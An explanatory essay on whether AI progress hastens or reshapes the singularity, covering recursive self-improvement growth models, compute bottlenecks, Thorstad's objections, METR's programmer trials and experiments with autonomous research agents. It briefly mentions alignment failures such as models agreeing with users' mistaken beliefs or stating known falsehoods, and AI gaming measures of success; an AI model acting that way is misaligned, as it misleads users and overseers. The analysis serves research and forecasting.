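# Whether AI progress hastens, delays or reshapes the singularity, and how to weigh what AI company researchers say about timing

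## What the singularity means, and what would count as delay

The singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machines far surpass people in intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most versions of the idea rest on a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Well-informed people disagree about when that loop might start, sometimes by decades, and about how fast it could go and what might limit it. The companies that build the systems hold much of the best evidence.

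### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. After von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann* that they had discussed how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The account is Ulam's recollection rather than von Neumann's own writing, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines.

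In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

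Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. He first used the word in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. His most cited essay on the subject, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He also gave dates more plainly than most of his successors have, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

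### Four things that people run together

Good inferred directly from a machine's ability to design machines that there would be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and other economists at several universities and research organisations dispute that inference in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

The mildest claim is that AI helps with AI research. Engineers use it to write code, run tests and look for faster methods. This counts as "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense, which means AI systems contributing to the development of better AI systems, with or without people involved. Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers use the term inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost everything humans have ever made, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its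 own improvement. A headline that gives a date for recursive self-improvement could be referring to either.

Full automation of AI research is a much stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to define *automatability*, which means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. People might still keep their jobs for a while after that, because companies adopt new tools slowly or the law requires human involvement.

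Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI's own contribution is enough to make progress faster and faster without any growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. A laboratory that doubles its pace by buying twice as many chips has accelerated, but not in this sense. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, points out that if each generation of a system improves by only half as much as the one before, the system can keep improving itself indefinitely without ever exceeding twice its starting intelligence. Self-sustaining acceleration does not require full automation either. It depends on how strongly each gain in AI capability contributes to the next, and that contribution could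 be large enough while people still do part of the work.

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. In formal models, the term means specifically that capability goes to infinity in finite time. Exponential growth doesn't do this, because a quantity that doubles every year gets very large but never infinite. But if the first doubling takes six months and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit within a year. No physical system will follow such a curve to the end, so outside formal models the term means only that capability rises very steeply for as long as the explosion lasts.

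### Timeline, takeoff, delay, reshaping

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters need to state the level, since their dates often differ only because they are predicting different milestones. One common milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Transformative AI could arrive without a singularity.

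Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and people describe it by its speed. Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. More recent estimates are usually less abrupt but still startling. METR, an organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate happen within months. A short timeline does not imply a fast takeoff. Human-level AI might arrive next year and then improve slowly, or arrive in 2050 and improve quickly.

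*Delay* means that a stated milestone arrives later than it otherwise would have. The twentieth century ended without the machine Good predicted, which shows that his guess was too early, but not that anything held the machine back. *Reshaping* means that the path changes, whatever the date. Takeoff might be slower, more uneven or more dependent on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe an uneven version. AI might rapidly get better at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including optimising AI software itself, while abilities that matter to the wider economy lag because the data to train them is missing. The self-improvement loop would then run fast inside the laboratory without a matching acceleration in the economy outside.

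One development can both hasten the start and slow the takeoff. As an invented example, suppose that training an AI system takes 100 units of computing work. Half goes to a process that AI tools are good at improving, and the other half can be reduced only through long trial runs on scarce chips. If good tools arrive early and cut the easy half tenfold, the total falls from 100 to 55, and some company can build a human-level system a year or two sooner than it otherwise could. When that system joins the research, though, only 5 units of easy savings remain, and removing them all makes training just 10% more efficient. Without the early tools, the system would have come later, but with all 50 units still to save, it could have quickly doubled efficiency. The structure of this example comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who call the result a "growth spurt" because AI rapidly improves the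 part it can and progress then stalls on the rest.

### How people measure the progress

Two inputs to AI progress come up often. *Compute* is the computing work available for training AI, running it or testing research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less compute. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

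Capability itself is harder, since it has no natural unit. Researchers usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. But leading models often reach the top of a benchmark within months, and any two models may never have taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way round this, and the research group Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score. They suppose that every model has a capability *C*, and that every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The predicted score is then

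score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce the real results, which in the original study meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the tests overlap, two models that share no test still end up on one scale.

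Ho and colleagues set the scale's arbitrary zero by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. Epoch's published index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI.

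Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do. Several models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involves images. A company that focuses its training on code can therefore raise its models' scores on the index with little improvement in other skills, which makes the index less useful for judging whether progress is becoming uneven.

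METR's measure, the *time horizon*, has a more intuitive unit. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its hundred-odd tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% (or 80%, for a stricter version). A two-hour horizon therefore means that the AI has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. The AI itself is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The result doesn't extend to all two-hour professional work, because the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and can be scored by a computer. The people METR times are also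 closer to new hires who have never seen the project than to colleagues who know it well.

The measure becomes very imprecise at the top of its range, because the best models now fail few of the tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

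The two measures rank models in a fairly similar order, but progress looks linear on one and exponential on the other. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, in a straight line. Translated into time horizons, that is a doubling every four or five months. Walsh had already made the general point that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale one picks. A steep chart is therefore poor evidence of acceleration, and an upward bend in a line that used to be straight on the same scale is better evidence.

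### Who expects what, and who gets to see

The fast view is that takeoff will begin within a few years and go quickly. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits it into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI and so speed it up dramatically; this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every mental task; and those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues along these lines in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose work *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, refers to an intelligence explosion in 2027 in the title of its November 2026 update. Williams points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. He leans towards accepting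 the direction and doubting the rest, though he grants that none of the arguments for doubt is conclusive. His disagreement with the fast view is mostly about whether AI progress reshapes the singularity. Ramez Naam doubts the speed on more empirical grounds. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the benchmark trends imply. In 2017 Walsh predicted superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, with no runaway to follow, but he was writing before the current generation of language models, so his date deserves less weight than his arguments.

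Outsiders cannot settle whether the pace of AI progress has changed from public models alone. Companies test and use systems before releasing them, and never release some of them, so their researchers may see a change of pace first. Mowshowitz, reporting on METR's 2026 investigation inside Anthropic, writes that one could argue from the public models that the pace has not changed, but not once the internal models are included. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

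The same researchers have a stake in what other people believe about progress, because their pay, their employer's funding and the rules it works under all depend in part on those beliefs. Their views still deserve attention, and people outside the companies also raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its co-authors, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. But access to a company's internal evidence does not guarantee a sound argument. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because a staff survey on the use of AI was small and its questions were too coarse. In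 its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that much of the remaining evidence was not public. METR had seen some of it through other work with the company, but most readers of such reports do not have that access.

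## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Better AI adds to the labour available for AI research, but each discovery makes the next one harder. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. The economist Charles Jones published a standard model of these effects in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth, and several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from it.

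### The basic equation

Let A be the level of AI software, in the sense of efficiency: when A doubles, a company gets the same capability from half the compute. Let L be the amount of research labour. In Jones's model,

rate at which A rises = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

The constant δ is the productivity of a single researcher. λ (lambda) is the return to extra research. It is at most 1, and usually lower because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, a fixed team raises A by a smaller percentage each year, whereas at 0 the percentage would stay constant.

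Now let AI do all the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the acceleration is self-sustaining. If λ is smaller, each gain makes the next one slower. The ratio r = λ/β sums this up, and the threshold is r = 1. It also has a plain meaning: in steady growth, r is the number of times that software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the same derivation but uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at exactly the same point.

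Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this the software feedback loop and treats it as the classic scenario. Ord adds that the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. He considers that a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

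### Two loops worked through

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 6 months, close to the pace some researchers estimate for AI software today. The table compares two values of β, with λ = 0.6 in both.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | up about 7% | down about 13% |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 4.5 months | 10.4 months |
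| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 21 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | 45 months | 121 months |
| Time to infinity | about 90 months | never |

With r = 1.2, efficiency doubles in 6 months, then in 5.6, then in 5.2, and infinitely many doublings fit into seven and a half years. With r = 0.75, efficiency still rises a thousandfold, but that takes ten years.

The two loops are hard to tell apart early on. The first three doublings take about 17 months with r = 1.2 and about 21 months with r = 0.75. Anyone who measured the pace for a year and a half could easily pick the wrong loop, given the error in such measurements.

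Self-sustaining acceleration need not be quick either. With β = 0.59, r is still above 1, but the model takes some 72 years to reach infinity. Speed can also differ for the same r, because the growth rate depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is again 1.2, but the model takes nearly 15 years instead of seven and a half. The starting pace matters too. If the first doubling takes two years, the whole process takes four times as long.

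Progress could accelerate on its own once r reaches 1, but AI can greatly speed up AI research below that threshold, because companies keep buying chips and more chips run more AI researchers. With r = 0.75, if hardware doubled every year, software would eventually double three times a year for as long as the purchases continued.

### When computing power is the scarce input

The basic equation leaves out experiments. Researchers need compute to test ideas for training AI. If AI labour multiplies while experiment compute stays fixed, the effect on AI progress depends on how well labour can substitute for compute.

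Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one makes up for a lack of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other. A bakery can replace one brand of flour with another, but extra flour does nothing for a bakery that is short of ovens. A *production function* expresses this in a formula. With L for labour and E for experiment compute, a common one is

research effort = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ),

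where ρ (rho) is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. Start with L and E both at 1, then raise labour a thousandfold and leave compute alone. With ρ = 0.5, research effort rises about 266-fold, because clever researchers find ways to learn more from each experiment. With ρ = −1, it doesn't even double, however many AI researchers the company adds. In the case exactly between substitutes and complements, it rises about 32-fold. Even that would be enough to change the result of the worked example. It halves the effective value of λ from 0.6 to 0.3, which is below β = 0.5, and the loop that reached infinity in seven and a half years now fizzles out.

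Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They looked at how AI companies' use of researchers and compute shifted as the relative price of the two changed. If a company switches readily to whichever becomes cheaper, the two are probably substitutes. Labour and compute came out as substitutes in one specification but as complements in another, which allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. Citing only one of these results therefore means choosing an assumption. Both economists later joined Cunningham's team, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

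Training compute could also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs and done much less for small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of software, T is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. Better software then raises capability only until A catches up with T, and after that, further gains require more training compute. This limit might not hold, according to Cunningham and colleagues, because researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs, and AI working with a fixed amount of compute might look for other methods.

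Compute also affects the size of the initial jump in the speed of progress, before any further acceleration. Tom Davidson of Forethought, interviewed in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thinks that perhaps only dozens of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations, while a company could run thousands or millions of AI copies. If research labour grows a thousandfold and nothing else limits progress, then with λ = 0.6 progress becomes 63 times as fast, and a six-month doubling takes three days. If labour and experiment compute are complements with ρ = −1, the same increase in labour shortens the doubling time only to four months.

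The fastest scenarios depend more on a large jump than on a high r. Davidson has suggested that capabilities could rise a thousandfold in a year. If that refers to efficiency, it means ten doublings in twelve months. When the first doubling takes six months, the basic model only just produces this growth with λ = 1 and ideas that never get harder to find. Such growth is much easier to reach if the arrival of AI researchers shortens the first doubling to a few weeks.

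### Estimates of how strong the loop is

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether the loop would accelerate. From the historical evidence, they concluded that software progress does not accelerate by itself while human researchers supply all the labour. They think the loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI supplies labour too. For that to happen, r must be above 1 and, as the arithmetic in the last section showed, limits on experiment compute must not hold back progress.

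Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that doubling A doubles research labour, and put two links in its place that researchers could measure. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software on capability) > 1.

The return to research is the same as r. They estimate it by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research input. On one estimate for the main phase of training, software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. They measure the effect of software on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of compute has added about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that a doubling of software efficiency does the same. They have almost no direct evidence of how much each point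 of capability adds to research effort, so they instead calculate how much it would have to add, which is about 15% per point.

They then compare this with the experience of Anthropic's engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold uplift. The economists conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself over this period but is probably getting stronger.

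Both sides of the comparison could be far from the true values. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it applies to people's work rather than to research as a whole. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has the same weight in research, a fourfold uplift in people's work raises total research effort by only about 60%. That is about 3% per point, a fifth of the threshold.

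The calculation could also be wrong in the other direction. They assumed that software progress triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Using that estimate, with research input still only tripling, would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% from the survey. This would reverse the conclusion without any new evidence about how useful AI is to researchers, which is a reason to treat the comparison of 9% with 15% as a demonstration of the method rather than a measurement.

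In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates a much larger shortfall. He calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did the research with full autonomy. If he means the same product that Cunningham and colleagues use, his estimate of it is between 0.1 and 0.2, while their survey figure implies about 0.6. Weighting labour at a third, as above, would reduce their figure to about 0.2, so the two estimates may differ more over labour's share of research than over AI. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, found it cogent but remained agnostic because it rests on many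 assumptions.

One reply to an estimate like Naam's is that it describes the present, and the loop gets stronger as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points of progress hides any recent rise, and whether progress accelerates depends on the value for the next model. This is a good reason not to read "5 to 10 times" as "decades away", although it doesn't show how fast the gap is closing. METR found that Anthropic improves its AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago, according to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. That finding is compatible with either view, because a company can speed up while its loop remains below the threshold.

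The other reply concerns data. If progress depends on human experts supplying new training data, AI researchers can't drive the loop alone. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts that data matters a great deal. In a study he ran with the Princeton student Jerry Han, better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (when a model learns from a large body of text) between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, and he expects AI to be able to do both. He also argues that a computer can check many results in AI research, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. His critic Cindy Wu replies that finding a measure AI can't game is most of the work.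 Patel's evidence covers pre-training and comes from public datasets, so it is weaker on the later phases of training, where companies spend heavily on data they don't publish.

### How a loop can accelerate without reaching infinity

In the basic model, any acceleration leads to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on the model's particular formula. If the rate at which A rises is proportional to A × log(A), for instance, growth eventually outpaces every exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Growth would follow this pattern if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers rose.

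His more important objection is that the model treats improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds, in which a company designs a model, trains it, and uses it to help design the next. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If every round takes three months, only 40 rounds fit into ten years, and 40 finite gains can't add up to an infinite one, however large they are. Reaching infinity by some date would take infinitely many rounds, so the rounds would have to shrink towards zero length quickly enough to all fit before that date.

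The gain per round hardly matters compared with how quickly the rounds shorten. In Ord's example, a loop's rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Those lengths add up to an unlimited total, so the loop never reaches infinity, even if the gains per round are astronomically large. If the rounds shrink only slightly faster, infinity becomes possible, even if each round adds less than the one before. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple version of such a loop, in which AIs doing research run on the chips they help improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the wait for the next.

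Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get anywhere near zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but that is a small part of improving AI. A better way to train a model takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. In the worked example with r = 1.2, the doubling time falls to three months after ten doublings. If no generation can take less than three months, and each one only doubles efficiency, the acceleration ends there, and efficiency keeps rising 16-fold a year until it reaches some other limit.

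Ord therefore expects that, if AI research does take off, progress will accelerate from human speed as AI takes over more of the work and the rounds shorten, then settle into a much faster but steady exponential, and eventually level off. The next decade could still be strange without a true singularity. If AI only made research ten times as fast, with no acceleration after that, each year would produce a decade of progress.

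### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes the best-known academic case that there will be no intelligence explosion. He argues against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which AI's general intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He argues that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that accelerating growth usually stops early. For example, in 1960 researchers fitted a curve to past world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. It matched the past data well, but birth rates fell, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

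His first specific objection is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept up with Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, only by using far more labour and money.

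In the growth model, all this is evidence that β is above 0, but an explosion requires only that β is below λ. Over the 43 years in which chip research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, chip capacity doubled about 21 times. That puts r at about 5, far above the threshold, even though research productivity fell sharply. Bloom's figures are for chips, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that r is 1 for AI software. But falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out acceleration, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include it.

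Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. This is what happens in the production function when labour and compute are complements, and nobody has shown that they aren't. But how much a bottleneck matters depends on how much speed-up it allows. If the limit is tenfold, Thorstad is right that there is no explosion in his sense, but the world still gets a decade of AI progress in a year. Similarly, physical limits guarantee that growth stops at some point, but that could be before or after AI far surpasses people.

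Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the quantities behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Ord answers, much like Walsh on scales, that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player whose rating rises linearly is multiplying the odds of beating a fixed opponent each year. The growth model can also accommodate Thorstad's claim, because the feedback loop depends on how much research AI does, however its intelligence is measured. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate already has capability rising linearly while efficiency grows exponentially.

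The objection counts more against claims about what an explosion would produce. On their figures, a thousandfold rise in software efficiency would add about 45 points to the capabilities index if the historical pattern holds, a little more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That gain would be dramatic if it came quickly, but it would fall well short of a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, a comparison Thorstad takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Thorstad's arguments are therefore much stronger against an unlimited explosion than against a few years of very fast progress, which is what most of the current dispute is about.

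### The missing measurements

The growth models make the disagreement precise but can't settle it, because researchers have barely measured the quantities the models depend on. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for their own research. This spending is also changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimate of r as one growth rate divided by another assumes steady growth, and a 100-fold change in one of the inputs violates that assumption.

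Ord raises a problem that better data would not solve. Whether a loop runs to infinity depends on its behaviour at every future level of A, but measurements cover only the levels that AI has already passed through. The loop's strength this year is some evidence of its strength next year. But current estimates of r for AI software are close to 1, where small errors lead to opposite forecasts.

Some of the gaps would be cheap to narrow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could test whether labour and compute are substitutes by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and comparing the results. Because that is expensive, they also propose using AI labour for the experiment, or just asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, and both.

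## Controlled experiments on AI-assisted research

The growth models depend on how much AI adds to research effort, which experiments can measure directly. If participants or tasks are randomly assigned AI help, any large difference in results probably comes from the AI. The best-known trials tested programmers, because programming is a large part of AI research. In a newer kind of experiment, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out long tasks) work on a research problem without human help, and their results are judged by experts or scored on benchmarks.

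### METR's trials with programmers

From February to June 2025, METR tested 16 experienced programmers on large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

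Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by about 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. A programmer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI would typically have thought it saved them about 30 minutes, when it really added 19.

The programmers were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones, so their overestimate of the time saved was specific to AI. METR also surveyed outside experts, who overestimated the savings by more. The 34 economists predicted savings of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.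 Becker and colleagues think that the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the projects' size and complexity contributed to the slowdown. They note that AI could still have saved time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

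| Trial | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new figures suggest that AI had started to save time, but both intervals include zero effect. METR's main worry was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

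Suppose a programmer has ten four-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 60 hours to 40, a saving of a third. If the programmer withholds the long task from the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Recorded times also became less reliable because people worked on other things while their agents ran. METR concludes that the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates, though it has only very weak evidence of how much larger. That conclusion depends on programmers knowing which tasks AI helps them with most, which the first trial gave some reason to doubt.

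The 2025 trial remains good evidence that AI tools can slow experts down on work they know well, but it is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. Its finding that programmers misjudged how the tools affected their speed is less likely to go out of date, because however good the tool, people still have to guess how long a task would have taken without it. The 19% slowdown could have been as small as 2%, but even that is far from the 20% saving the programmers felt.

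A reported uplift can be overstated and still reflect a real speedup. The programmers in the first trial estimated their uplift at 1.25, but it was actually 0.84, a slowdown, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated their fourfold uplift to the same degree, the true figure would still be about 2.7. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the gain per point of capability would then fall from 9% to about 6%. Nobody knows whether the error is the same size at larger uplifts, such as the twelvefold uplift in some staff polls.

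### Agents on their own

Two experiments that researchers published in the summer of 2026 used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and had very different results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that researchers can adjust separately. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and additional credit for chips to run experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers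 as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and wrote complete papers. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' research judgement was much worse. One planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after 5. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets that were too weak to be conclusive. An AI reviewer supplied by the team rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

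Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. No human researcher tried the same questions in six days, so the agents were compared with people who had worked for months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left much of their budget unused. They repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. It spent all its credit in just over two days but otherwise failed in similar ways. They couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 at full strength because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

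Most of the core team work at Princeton, and the team discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The philanthropies Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences funded the project, and OpenAI provided credits for testing its own model.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents problems with a much clearer measure of success. An alignment failure is a way in which a model behaves contrary to what its developers intend, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or stating something that it knows to be false. For each of ten such failures, five agents spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train a small model out of it. Every attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and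 calculated, for each one,

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that rises from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. The program combined these shares using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the model on just one of the benchmarks. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

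For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

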